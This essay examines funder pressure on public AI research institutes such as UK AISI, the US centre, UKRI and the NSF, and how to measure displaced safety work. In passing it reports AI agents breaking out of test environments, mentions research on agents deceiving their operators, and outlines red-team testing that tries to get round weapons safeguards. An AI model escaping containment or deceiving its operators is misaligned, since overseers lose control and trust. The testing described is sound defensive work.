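# Funder pressure on public AI research institutes and the protection of safety work

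## Public AI research bodies, their funders and the work at risk

Public AI research institutes are organisations that governments pay to study artificial intelligence, and some study whether AI systems are safe. A government may employ the researchers itself, give grants to universities and charities, or hire laboratories that already work on weapons and energy. Each arrangement gives the funder some influence over the research. Funder pressure means any use by a funder of money, appointments, remit or permission to publish that changes what a research body does or says.

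Redirection is a change in priorities that the funder asked for or imposed. Displacement is a resulting fall in the amount, scope or public availability of safety work. Redirection does not always cause displacement, since a minister may turn an institute towards defence and leave its safety team bigger than before. Safety work can also shrink without redirection, for example when companies hire a safety team's best people.

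In 2025, Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the country's AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) the AI Security Institute, and later pressed the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, to concentrate on defence. The US government's AI testing body (the US centre) began within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it that year without "safety" in its name, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

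### Safety research, evaluation and the security mission

Safety research is the study of how AI systems can cause harm, through failure, misuse or loss of human control, and how to prevent it. Governments have sometimes defined the field very broadly. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the paper with which Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) founded UK AISI, covers physical, psychological, social and economic harms to individuals as well as nations.

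Evaluation is narrower than safety research. It is structured testing of an AI model to find out what it can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards hold. Plenty of safety research, such as work on new training methods, involves no evaluation. An evaluation also does not certify a system. DSIT said that UK AISI would not designate any system "safe" and would bear no responsibility for a company's decision to release a system.

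A security mission is limited to threats to the state and public, such as cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons, and hostile foreign use of AI. The term may confuse readers of the founding paper, because in 2023 DSIT used "AI security" to mean protecting AI systems from attackers. In the institute's present name, "security" mostly means protecting people from what others do with AI.

Testing whether a model helps someone build a weapon is safety research, evaluation and security work at once. The testers obtain a model, often before release. They ask it for help with the steps of making a pathogen or a toxic agent, try to get round the safeguards that should make it refuse, and have specialists judge whether the answers would help an attacker. Then they tell the company what they found. According to *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, an article from the Washington think tank CEPA,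 UK AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses of this kind, and OpenAI fixed them all before releasing GPT-5. The company Scale AI published DualChem, a test set for chemistry risks, through a partnership with the US centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

To test a model for discrimination, a tester might give it pairs of job applications, identical except for the applicant's name, and compare the scores. This is plainly evaluation, and it is safety research on DSIT's definition. DSIT listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among UK AISI's early testing priorities. But this kind of discrimination does not threaten national security. When Kyle (2025) explained the institute's new name to the chair of the Commons science committee, his examples were weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The trade press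 immediately inferred that the institute would drop bias and free speech from its work (Computing, *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'*).

The scope of a security mission can change, though, and it can include work that sounds like safety research. One example is work on loss of control, where an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. After a run of incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament as AI minister that public safety and national security could be at risk if control techniques failed to keep pace. Work stays within the remit if a minister can describe the problem it addresses as a threat to the nation, and that is a harder case to make for discrimination testing.

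### Who employs the staff, appoints the head and pays

| Kind of body | Example in AI | Employer of the staff | Who appoints the head | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit inside a department | UK AISI | The Cabinet Office | Ministers and senior officials | The department's budget |
| Charity founded by universities | Alan Turing Institute | The charity | Its trustees | Largely a research council, with other public and private partners |
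| National laboratory | US Energy Department laboratories | In nearly every case, a contractor | The contractor, with the department's approval | Largely the Energy Department |
| Research council | Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) | UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) | Ministers | The department responsible for science |
| Statutory agency | Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) | The agency | Ministers choose the chair and chose the first chief executive | The department responsible for science |

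A unit inside a government department is closest to its funder, because the funder is also its employer. UK AISI is part of the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government. A new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, moved it there in July 2026 when he broke up DSIT, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The US centre is part of the Commerce Department.

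The Turing Institute is an arm's-length body, meaning a publicly funded organisation that ministers do not run from day to day. Its trustees owe their legal duty to the charity. This duty protects them from ministers' orders but does little to reduce their dependence on a grant.

National laboratories came to AI from other fields. According to NIST, ten Energy Department laboratories joined a taskforce that the US centre set up in November 2024 to test models for nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber risks. The laboratories have classified knowledge and equipment that no university has, and they serve customers whose main business is defence.

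A research council distributes government research money, usually on expert advice, and most of the people it pays work at universities. Britain has no council solely for AI, but EPSRC funds much of the field. UKRI, the body that contains the councils, received £38.6 billion for 2026 to 2030, according to Times Higher Education's *Patrick Vallance and Liz Kendall leave DSIT roles in reshuffle*. Ministers can still influence how the money is distributed. Patrick Vallance, science minister until July 2026, instigated a "major shake-up" of how UKRI allocates its funding, according to Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to ‘fundamental policy redesign’*.

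A statutory agency is one that a legislature created by law. Parliament created ARIA, which funds high-risk research, through a 2022 Act, and its Safeguarded AI programme works on AI safety. Neither UK AISI nor the US centre was created this way. In June 2026 a House of Representatives committee advanced a bill to establish the US centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

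### The levers a funder holds

Changing the overall budget is the least targeted way for a funder to apply pressure, and the easiest to use without giving reasons. In Britain the Treasury settles each department's total, the department divides its share among its bodies, and each body's managers decide which posts to fill. Under a flat settlement, some people leave and nobody replaces them. Managers then protect the projects the funder asks about, and another project ends without any official having to name it. An institute's size also matters. In 2024 the American institute had $10 million and about a dozen staff. UK AISI says it now has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff.

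A funder that sets conditions on renewal grants money for a fixed term, states what the body must show to get more, gathers evidence as the term runs out, and then decides. DSIT promised to continue UK AISI's annual funding to the end of the decade, provided the institute could demonstrate "the continued requirement for that level of public funds", which the department itself would judge. An institute facing such a condition writes its case well before the deadline, in terms the funder will like, and then has to deliver what it promised. Core funding, which an institute may allocate itself, gives it more freedom than money for named projects, but renewal conditions can apply to both.

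A new remit takes longer to affect research. After the minister publishes a mission, managers turn it into objectives. Every proposal must then cite an objective, and work that fits none of them lapses at the next planning round. A new name signals the same change to outsiders, including job applicants judging what kind of place they would be joining.

Control over who heads an institute may be a funder's strongest means of pressure, since the head picks the team leaders and decides which findings go to ministers. A funder can choose a sympathetic head, decline to reappoint an uncooperative one, or leave the post empty, so that an acting head runs the institute while hoping for the permanent job. The US centre had no permanent leader in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The power to dismiss a head also creates pressure. Some officials have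 for-cause protection, a legal rule that lets the government dismiss them only for stated reasons such as neglect or misconduct. Without it, the possibility of dismissal can influence officials even if nobody mentions it. Reporting lines can change even less formally. Officials at the US centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

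Performance reviews are a normal part of public funding, and an institute that wastes public money ought to fail one. The pressure comes from the terms of the review. The funder chooses the reviewers and the criteria, the institute supplies evidence, the panel reports, and the funder ties the next grant to the panel's recommendations. If the criterion is economic growth, a team that builds software for hospitals can point to its customers, but a team whose tests led a company to fix a dangerous flaw can show only that harm did not occur.

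Staffing limits include headcount caps, pay scales, hiring freezes and security clearance. They do the most harm where skills are scarce. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that UK AISI competes for staff with AI companies that pay more. A department that insisted on ordinary civil service terms could therefore weaken the institute without changing its research plan. Reassignment also removes people without dismissing anyone. In October 2026 the Trump administration was planning to move three senior officials from the US centre to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news site The Information.

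The last step in a project is getting permission to publish. In a government unit, a draft typically goes from its author to a manager and then to officials who check it for policy, security and press problems. A company that supplied the model may also ask for cuts to protect its secrets. Any of them can delay the paper, and a long enough delay has the same effect as a refusal. Some of this checking is necessary, because a full account of how to defeat a model's weapons safeguards would help an attacker do it. But outsiders can't tell whether officials withheld a paper because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing. ABC News reported that the US centre has stopped publishing its research. By contrast, a university researcher with a council grant ordinarily submits a paper to a journal without asking any minister.

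### Anticipatory compliance

Researchers often change course before anyone orders it, because they guess from some signal what a funder wants. This is called anticipatory compliance. Suppose a team that tests models for discrimination reads a minister's speech about security, knowing that its funding comes up for renewal in the spring. The team leader leaves discrimination out of the new plan and proposes a study of fraud. A junior colleague sees this and picks a different subject for her next paper. Nobody in the department has told them to stop, so the minister could truthfully tell a parliamentary committee that there was no such instruction.

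The absence of an order is therefore weak evidence that a funder exerted no pressure. Nor does it show that the funder did, since researchers also change direction because a field has gone stale or because the minister's argument persuaded them. Anticipatory compliance is more likely if the plan changed after the signal but before any new evidence about the risk, and if the people involved give one reason in public and another in private.

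Sometimes a team changes only how it describes its research. It may keep its discrimination tests but describe them as work on the reliability of public services. This makes the research harder to find, and a critic who counts titles will wrongly report that there is less of it.

### How safety institutes came to depend on ministers

In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the British government announced a £100 million taskforce on the most advanced AI models. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, when Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The United States announced its own institute the same month, and Japan established one in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces both to the British example and counts seven jurisdictions with such a body by autumn 2024.

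DSIT gave two main reasons for putting the work inside government. First, most testing of the leading models happened inside the companies that made them, and outsiders could not verify the results. Second, only a government could test for some national security risks, because the testers needed secret knowledge.

The institutes had no power to compel cooperation. DSIT wrote that UK AISI "is not a regulator", and companies gave it access to their models voluntarily. Araujo and colleagues saw advantages in this, because institutes without regulatory duties could stay small, expert and quick, and avoid much of the politics around AI. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, enforces the EU's AI Act. According to CFG's *The AI Safety Institute Network*, the office's wider scope means that it must balance safety against innovation and the adoption of AI.

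An institute that cannot compel companies to cooperate depends on the government's willingness to legislate. Araujo and colleagues suggest that companies opened their models to the institutes partly because refusal risked stronger enforcement later. A minister who rules out regulation reduces that risk, which weakens the institute's bargaining position even if its budget is not cut. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, called for a UK regulator with power to compel access, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). In November, Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that UK AISI still relied on the companies' goodwill.

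The lack of a founding statute is a separate weakness, and probably the more serious one when funders apply pressure. Where no law fixes a body's purpose, a minister can rename it, move it or rewrite its mission without the legislature's approval. In an interview with CEPA, Herbie Bradley, who helped set up UK AISI, credited its success to early political will, freedom to operate, funding and talented staff. Ministers supplied the first three and could withdraw them. Ministers also change jobs, and Michelle Donelan, who signed the founding paper, had two successors as technology secretary before Burnham abolished the department in July 2026.

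## Deciding who may set the research agenda: ministers, councils and scientists

A minister who tells a public institute to drop one subject and take up another may be doing the ordinary work of government, though critics often call it political interference. Voters elect ministers partly to decide how to spend public money, and the British government has promised £86 billion for research and development between 2026 and 2030. Anyone who calls a redirection improper needs a standard that they would also apply to a redirection they liked.

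### The customer-contractor principle

Victor Rothschild made the classic case for ministerial direction in 1971. He had coordinated research at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell and then ran Prime Minister Edward Heath's think tank. The Ministry of Agriculture had complained for years that the Agricultural Research Council ignored farmers' needs, and Heath's government asked Rothschild to look into it. He concluded that applied research, meaning research with a practical purpose, must have a customer, a government department that would specify what it wanted. Then "the contractor does it (if he can); and the customer pays" (quoted in Parker, 2016, *The Rothschild report (1971) and the purpose of government-funded R&D*).

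The argument for letting ministers decide rests partly on accountability, since taxpayers supply the money and ministers have to answer to Parliament for what it achieves. Rothschild added that scientists, however distinguished, "cannot be so well qualified to decide what the needs of the nation are" as the people responsible for meeting those needs. Scientists also have their own interests, since those who advise giving a field more money often work in it. Dixon (1971), writing in *The Spectator* a few weeks after the report came out, complained of "special pleading" by scientists who wanted the existing system left alone.

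Rothschild exempted basic research, which people do for the sake of knowledge. For the rest, he proposed transferring 77% of the Agricultural Research Council's government grant, 50% of the Natural Environment Research Council's and 25% of the Medical Research Council's to departments, which would commission research. He never explained how he arrived at these figures. Davies reports in *Rothschild reversed* that the government received more than 400 responses to its consultation, of which 58% opposed the plan and 26% supported it. Heath's government adopted the plan anyway in 1972, with smaller transfers. The agricultural council lost £10 million, about half its budget.

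The medical part of the scheme lasted less than a decade. The health department relied on scientific advisers, some of whom also did research for it, and Davies found that they pursued their own agendas. In 1979 a parliamentary committee concluded that the department had largely handed the customer's role back to the Medical Research Council, and in 1981 the government returned the council's money. Davies mostly blames senior medical administrators, who banded together. Rothschild's supporters can read the episode as proof that scientists will take over any system that allows it, while critics can reply that the department never knew enough to be a customer. On either reading, a minister can direct research only if the department employs people who understand it.

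### Why a funder may be a poor judge of what to ask

Rothschild took his model from Shell, where research supplied new products and processes. Parker, who spent most of his career as a government scientist, thinks this left out much of what governments need from science, such as warnings of trouble. In the 1960s the Ministry of Agriculture and its research council both wanted farms to produce more food and disagreed only about how. By the 1980s overproduction had become a problem, and the ministry had taken on new goals in conservation and land management. A department that bought only the answers it wanted in 1971 would have had little reason to pay for an early study of the damage from overproduction.

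The problem is worse if the funder also promotes the technology. A finding of danger then counts against the funder's own policy. No official has to hide anything, because officials who will be judged on growth can simply commission other studies. Burnham's new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade combines science with the promotion of industry. Salmon (2026), in *Chris McDonald sets out the government’s innovation priorities*, reports the new science minister telling universities that the prime minister wanted to put "science in the service of industry". This is a legitimate aim and McDonald stated it openly. But it gives his department a weak motive to look for reasons why a British AI product should stay off the market. (UK AISI, in the Cabinet Office, is outside that department.)

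Changes of direction also waste research that takes years. A doctorate takes three or four years, and a study that follows people's use of AI may take longer. In April 2025 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) ended Casey Fiesler's grant for research on AI literacy more than a year early, without an official explanation, according to Miller and Zimmer (2025) in the *New York Times*. Eos, a science magazine, reported that Maddy Jalbert lost a two-year fellowship on online misinformation after eight months. By that stage, money has usually been spent on preparing a project that has produced few results.

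Ministers can fairly reply that money can also sit for years in projects that are making no progress. In 2025 DSIT said it wanted to be able to deprioritise investment that was not "delivering the outcomes expected", according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI’s annual budget to hit nearly £10 billion by end of decade*. That is sensible for a project whose battery will not hold its charge, but it suits safety research less well, because the most useful outcome may be one the department did not expect or want.

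A department should not be the only customer for research on a technology it promotes, but it does not follow that scientists should set the agenda alone.

### The Haldane principle and section 103

British scientists who object to ministers directing research usually appeal to the Haldane principle, the idea that researchers rather than politicians should decide how to spend research money. They trace it to a 1918 report on the machinery of government by Richard Haldane, a Liberal politician and lawyer.

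The historian David Edgerton says that the Haldane report contains no such principle. In *Lessons from the past* (2019), he explains that Haldane knew departments did most government research and wanted semi-independent councils to work alongside them on different things. For an earlier paper, *The 'Haldane Principle' and other invented traditions in science policy*, Edgerton searched Hansard, *Nature* and an archive of academic journals and found nobody using the phrase "Haldane principle" in this sense before the 1960s. He credits the invention to Lord Hailsham, a former Conservative science minister, who used it in 1964 to attack Labour's new Ministry of Technology.

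Politicians have since used the Haldane principle for opposite purposes. In the 1970s Rothschild dismissed it as having "little or no bearing" on government research. In 2009 the minister John Denham endorsed a version that left overall strategy to the government and detailed priorities to researchers. The science policy blog Soft Machines recorded that a later government cited Haldane when it announced new research institutes, in support of "the legitimate role of Ministers" in large investment decisions.

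In section 103 of the *Higher Education and Research Act 2017*, Parliament defined the Haldane principle narrowly. Under its definition, decisions about particular proposals are "best taken" after someone has assessed their quality and likely impact, for example by peer review. Ministers "must have regard to" the principle when they give UKRI money for the research councils, attach conditions to that money or issue directions. They must also consider UKRI's advice and the balance of funding between the councils and Research England, which funds English universities.

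The section forbids very little. If a minister never considered the principle before ordering UKRI to reject a proposal that reviewers had ranked first, a court could quash the order. But having regard to a principle means weighing it, and a minister who did so and gave reasons for departing from it would have a respectable defence.

Most of the ways a funder can apply pressure do not involve individual proposals. A minister may cut the total budget, favour AI over astronomy, close a programme, or require that research contribute to growth, and section 103 does not protect the projects that suffer as a result. The section gives researchers no right to publish, and it does not cover those whom a department employs directly, such as researchers at UK AISI, because it governs only ministers' dealings with UKRI.

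### How far a research council shields researchers

A council shields researchers by putting several steps between the minister and the project. The minister sets a budget. The council invites proposals, outside experts score them, a panel ranks them, and the council funds as many as it can afford in rank order. The minister normally does not see individual proposals, so has no good opportunity to object to one.

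This works best for grants that let researchers choose their own subjects, which are a small part of what UKRI does. Until 2025 ministers confirmed a budget for each council, as Kyle did for 2025–26. In December 2025 UKRI replaced those budgets with four categories it calls "buckets".

| UKRI budget category | 2026–27 (£ million) | 2029–30 (£ million) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity-driven research | 3,653 | 3,638 | −0.4% |
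| Strategic government and societal priorities | 1,924 | 2,176 | +13% |
| Supporting innovative companies | 1,638 | 1,945 | +19% |
| Enabling and strengthening UK research | 2,004 | 2,227 | +11% |
| Total | 9,220 | 9,986 | +8% |

These are cash figures, so inflation will turn flat funding into a real-terms cut. Some of the shift is an accounting change, because UKRI is moving certain university funds from the curiosity-driven category to others in 2027. Still, grants for which researchers propose the subject total £3.3 billion over the four years, less than 9% of UKRI's budget. EPSRC's share of these grants rises from £292 million to £295 million a year.

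UKRI's targeted spending on AI, counting both the strategic and the company programmes, more than doubles from £244 million a year to £524 million. Spending on defence and national security falls from £147 million to £138 million, despite ministers' emphasis on it. UKRI publishes one line for AI, with no separate figure for safety, and warns that the new allocations are not directly comparable with the old ones. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the budget whether AI safety funding is rising or falling.

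Ian Chapman, UKRI's chief executive, defends the change as a way to show how UKRI gets "from our mission to our money" (Chapman, in *Ian Chapman maps the changes to UKRI’s budget between 2026 and 2030*). This is a good argument, and Rothschild would have approved of it. A senior UKRI executive now leads each priority programme and develops it with government departments. UKRI also wants an average of £3 of private investment for every £1 of public money. That investment will probably be easier to find for a new product than for a study of that product's faults.

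Ministers have since pushed further. In September 2026 McDonald called grant competitions "essentially a value-destroying activity", though he described this as a personal view. Salmon reports that he said fewer competitions would require clearer direction from the government, and that he named defence, reindustrialisation and public services as areas that might need more research. The next month UKRI offered its staff voluntary exits and listed AI, quantum technologies and national security among the sectors it was investing in. UKRI can also put pressure on institutes, as it did with its review of the Turing Institute.

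An unpopular decision by a research council can draw in politicians. The Science and Technology Facilities Council, another part of UKRI, was short of money and decided to stop funding e-MERLIN, a network of radio telescopes run from Jodrell Bank in north-west England, after March 2028. On 1 September 2026 Burnham promised Parliament that he would find a way to save Jodrell Bank. Nine days later a government whip in the House of Lords still defended the council's decision as the result of an "evidence-based prioritisation process" (Hansard's *Jodrell Bank Observatory* (2026)). The University of Manchester was still looking for other funding in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Manchester seeks alternative Jodrell funds despite Burnham pledge* (2026).

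The blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out in *A Reprieve for Jodrell Bank?* that if the council had to find the £2.8 million from its existing budget, it would have to cut equally good science that lacked such political support. That seems right, and it gives reason to doubt that politicians' interventions are harmless when they favour research. A small team studying how AI agents deceive their operators would lack Jodrell Bank's fame and would struggle to get a prime minister to speak up for it in Parliament.

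### The National Science Foundation since January 2025

The NSF, the main American funder of basic science, also relies on expert review. On 18 April 2025 it published new priorities (*Updates on priorities*, 2025) and began cancelling grants that reviewers had already approved. Nextgov's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025) put the first wave at about 430 grants worth $328 million. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting team, claimed 402 grants and $233 million. AERA's *NSF Continues Grant Terminations* (2025) reported more than 1,700 cancellations by late May, including 800 in science education and nearly 300 in the social and behavioural sciences.

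None of these counts lists AI safety separately. The cancelled AI projects that reporters described mostly concerned how people use the technology. Besides Fiesler's grant, they included one at the Rochester Institute of Technology for a tool to detect AI-generated photos and videos (Myers, *Trump Administration Cancels Scores of Grants to Study Online Misinformation*, 2025). There is less evidence that the NSF targeted technical work on whether AI systems behave as their makers intend. Its budget request for 2027 still lists both AI and a programme called Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace among its agency-wide investments (NSF, *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress*, 2026).

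Records made public in October 2026 give some idea of who chose which grants to terminate. On 19 May 2025 Zachary Terrell, a DOGE affiliate working at the NSF, wrote that the White House had "just sent me a list of misinformation related grants that should be terminated", according to FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* (2026). He had also used a list from the office of Florida's governor. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told Congress that the White House was not involved in which proposals the NSF funded. When FedScoop asked about the contradiction, a spokesperson replied that Kratsios had been speaking for his own office, which doesn't explain the White House list.

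New awards then fell as well. The NSF was on course for about 6,100 in the financial year ending in September 2026, 46% below the 2021 to 2024 average and the fewest since the early 1980s, according to *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少* (Wen, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Nature*. This was partly because the agency had switched to paying for grants in full at the start. A bigger reason was that it put $1 billion of its $8.8 billion into a central account, most of it for a programme supporting fields such as AI and advanced materials, according to an unnamed employee. The social science directorate had made 84 awards by August, about 11% of its usual number. Many were on AI, but sociology, economics and political science received no new awards.

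The NSF protected AI while cutting back the disciplines that study AI's effects on society. *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* (Widder, 2026) argues that Congress's spending committees never stopped defending the NSF, but a legislature can protect an agency's total budget and still lose control of which subjects the agency funds. Peer review did not help much either, because it protects a proposal only when the funding decision is made, and the NSF cancelled these grants afterwards.

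### The Lighthill report

Scientists can shrink a field without ministers' involvement. In the early 1970s, Britain's Science Research Council, an ancestor of EPSRC, was getting more and more applications for AI research. The council wanted an outside opinion, so its chairman asked James Lighthill, a mathematician best known for his work on fluids who had never worked in AI.

Lighthill divided the field into three parts. He approved of two of them, automation for practical purposes and computer models of the brain, and expected both to merge into neighbouring subjects. The third part lay between these two and was the attempt to build robots and general problem-solving programs, which he thought had failed. His main technical reason was the combinatorial explosion. A program that searches through possible moves may do well on a toy problem, but the possibilities multiply so fast as the problem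 grows that the same method is hopeless on a real one.

The council published Lighthill's report in 1973, together with replies from AI researchers who disagreed. His criticism of the search methods of his day was right, but he badly misjudged the field's prospects. British funding for AI then shrank, and work continued at only a few universities until the government launched Alvey, a large computing programme, in 1983. It is uncertain how much of this decline Lighthill caused, since the biggest British group, at Edinburgh, was also quarrelling internally. The historian Jon Agar, in *What is science for?* (2020), found that the council had given Lighthill a preliminary steer, so the review was less independent than it looked.

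Distance from ministers did not protect British AI research from one sceptical reviewer and a council ready to agree with him. A council also has to divide a limited budget among competing disciplines, and when a field is new, few of its researchers sit on the council's committees.

### A rule about questions and answers

A workable rule is that funders may choose the research questions but may not dictate the answers or decide whether unwelcome ones are published. The taxpayer's claim on public money supports both parts of this rule. Someone has to decide what the money is for, and ministers can lose their jobs over that decision. But taxpayers who have paid to find out whether a system is dangerous gain nothing from a false answer, or from a true one that is never published. Funders may still withhold details that would help an attacker, though that exception also needs limits.

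Applying the rule means asking whether the funder changed a research question or interfered with an answer. A minister who announces that next year's money will go to research on cyberattacks rather than discrimination has changed a question. If her officials ask a team to soften its conclusion, or hold back a finished paper until after an election, they have interfered with an answer. The minister's decision may be foolish, but that alone does not make it improper.

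The Rochester grant is a hard case. The Trump administration had won an election, and the NSF objected in its statement of priorities that research on misinformation could help to restrict lawful speech. That is a view about which questions the public should pay for, so under the rule the NSF could have refused to fund any more such work, however useful a deepfake detector might be. But it stopped projects that were already running. A funder that can do so at any time can wait for early results and then cancel the projects whose results it dislikes, and researchers who know this will be wary of reaching such results. Terrell's message identified the grants by their subject, and I don't infer from it that anyone had looked at their results. Even so, cancelling the projects midway broke the rule, unless the NSF can point to misconduct or plain failure.

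The Lighthill case is hard for the opposite reason, because the council easily passes the rule. It chose which questions to fund, and it printed the objections next to the report. Yet Britain lost much of a field, including people who might have shown Lighthill to be wrong. The rule tests whether a funder behaved properly, but even one that did can cause a good deal of displacement. The harm was limited because researchers elsewhere, especially in the United States, had other funders and carried on.

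The rule fails when nobody else can continue the work. For example, a government team might be testing a model that another department is about to buy. The model gives dangerous medical advice in trial runs, but before the team can do the full study, its managers move everyone to work on cyberattacks. The managers have suppressed the answer, yet a literal reading of the rule would allow this because they only changed the question. They altered no finding, and there was no paper to block. A university could not easily take over the study, because it may have no access to the model before release, and for weapons risks it would also lack the necessary secret knowledge.

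When a funder has a stake in the result and no other body can study the question, the funder's decision to drop it deserves as much suspicion as suppressing findings. The funder should then have to publish its reasons, let the current study finish, and pass the data to someone who can continue the work.

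## Measuring whether safety work was pushed out

A funder can behave properly and still reduce safety research, so anyone judging a redirection has to check separately what happened to the work. Institutes under pressure tend to change several things at once. They may hire people, drop a topic and tighten their publication rules in the same year, which lets ministers and critics each quote a true figure that supports them. Fixing the measurement procedure in advance makes it harder to choose a figure after seeing the results.

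### Four steps

An evaluator first needs a record of the institute's safety work before the pressure began. It should cover people, money, projects and publications for at least two years, because any single year may be unusual. It should also define safety research, so that the same definition can be used for later years. Annual reports, approved project plans and archived web pages are good sources because they predate any dispute. The record should also start before researchers began to anticipate the pressure. If they guessed in January what the minister would ask for in June and changed their work, a record of their work in May would already include part of the effect.

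The next step is to identify how the funder may have applied pressure, and when. The means may be a funding cut, a new remit, a new head or a change in who approves papers, and each should have different effects. A rule on publication ought to reduce the number of papers without affecting hiring, and a new head cannot have closed a project that ended before she arrived. If the changes at the institute don't fit the type and date of the suspected pressure, they probably have another cause.

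The third step is to measure the change in money, staff, topics and published output. Each needs its own figures, as an amount and as a share of the total, with money adjusted for inflation. Publications lag behind the rest because a team may go on publishing for two years from studies it began before the pressure, and so look productive even after it has lost half its staff. Counting studies started as well as finished gives an earlier warning. Outsiders may have little evidence about unpublished findings except surveys that ask researchers about suppression.

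The last step is to ask what would have happened anyway. Nobody can observe that, so researchers look for a comparison group that the funder left alone and subtract its change:

effect = (affected group after − before) − (comparison group after − before)

Suppose a safety team shrinks from 30 people to 24 after its government asks the institute to redirect its work. Over the same period, a similar team abroad, whose government made no such request, shrinks from 30 to 27 because AI companies are hiring. The estimated effect of the redirection is (24 − 30) − (27 − 30) = −3, so it explains three of the six lost posts. Economists call this a difference-in-differences estimate. It assumes that the two teams would have changed by the same amount without the redirection, which is more plausible if they had changed by similar amounts in earlier years.

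### Signals that mislead

A new name is the easiest change to notice, but it may mean nothing, because an institute can change its name and keep every project. Checking whether safety work was pushed out requires comparing which systems staff tested before and after the change, what methods they used, and what harms they looked for.

Safety work can also move to another body, as American reactor-safety research did when Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in the 1970s, so the country does not necessarily lose the work when the first institute does. But a formal transfer preserves little if the specialists resign or the new body cannot get the same access to unreleased models, so evaluators need to trace the people and the access as well as the budget line.

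Some projects were failing before anyone applied pressure. Managers under pressure have a motive to say this about any project they close, so the useful evidence is what they recorded before the pressure began, such as a poor review or a missed deadline. Criticism that first appears afterwards deserves less weight.

A growing budget, by contrast, can be falsely reassuring, because safety's share of it may fall or the money may go to different people on different terms. The total budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, suggests that little has changed under Trump. But *These 6 charts show how NIH research funding has been reshaped* (Kim, 2026) reports experts' view that the total masks deeper disruption.

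### A worked example

An invented institute employs 100 people, of whom 30 work on safety. A minister gives it a security mission and more money. Two years later it looks like this:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff | 100 | 150 | +50% |
| Safety staff | 30 | 36 | +20% |
| Safety staff as a share of all staff | 30% | 24% | −6 percentage points |
| Evaluations completed in the year | 20 | 20 | None |
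| Evaluations published | 18 | 4 | −78% |

The minister is right that more people work on safety, but a critic would also be right that safety now gets a smaller share of the institute's effort. At the old share, it would have 45 people instead of 36. The number of published evaluations has also fallen from 18 to 4, so the work is less visible to a university researcher who relied on them, whatever happened to the staff.

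Each figure matters for a different purpose. Completed evaluations matter most for finding dangerous flaws before a company releases a model, and the institute still does 20. It now needs six more people to do them, which could mean that the tests have become harder or that the team has become slower. The institute has lost most of its value as a way for outsiders to check the government's judgement.

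The fall in publication could have two different causes. One is a change in topics. Suppose the institute has always withheld evaluations of weapons risks and published everything else. If it did 2 weapons evaluations and 18 others before the change, and 16 and 4 afterwards, its published evaluations would fall from 18 to 4 without any change in its publication rule. The other is that the topics stayed the same and officials began blocking papers they would once have passed, which could produce the same totals. Telling the two apart requires a list of every evaluation by subject, including the unpublished ones. Under the rule about questions and answers, only the blocking is improper on its face.

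The fourth step determines whether "less" is a fair complaint. If the Treasury would have paid for the 50 new posts without a security mission, the institute would have had 45 safety staff, and the redirection left it with nine fewer. If the money came only because of the mission, the institute would have stayed at the original 30, and the redirection added six. Ministers will claim the second. A budget bid from before the redirection would help to settle it by showing what the institute had asked for and what officials had been willing to give.

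If the redirection caused the fall in publication, that counts as displacement, because less of the institute's work is available to the public. Nobody could tell from the staffing figures alone whether the institute did more or less safety work than it would have without the redirection.

### What it costs to change a scientist's subject

The 50 new posts are a realistic feature of the example, because a funder usually finds it easier to hire different people than to redirect the ones it has. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimated how much money it takes to move a scientist to another topic. The NIH mostly lets scientists propose their own topics, but it sometimes sets money aside for a topic that its officials or Congress want studied and issues a request for applications. Myers used software to compare the words of each request with those of each scientist's earlier papers,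 giving more weight to rare terms, and then looked at who applied. His model also accounted for competition, because a scientist may stay away from a well-funded request if she expects many rivals.

Myers found that getting a scientist to move one standard deviation further from her past work takes about a fourfold increase in her expected grant money. In a 2018 draft, whose abstract appeared in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), Myers put the extra cost at $1 million a year.

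One standard deviation is a small change of topic. Myers gives the example of researchers who have just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. They might next test a dengue vaccine in monkeys or develop a method to monitor genetic changes in viruses, and most outsiders would call all of this virology. Money had some effect on who applied, but closeness to past work had far more. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile of closeness had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

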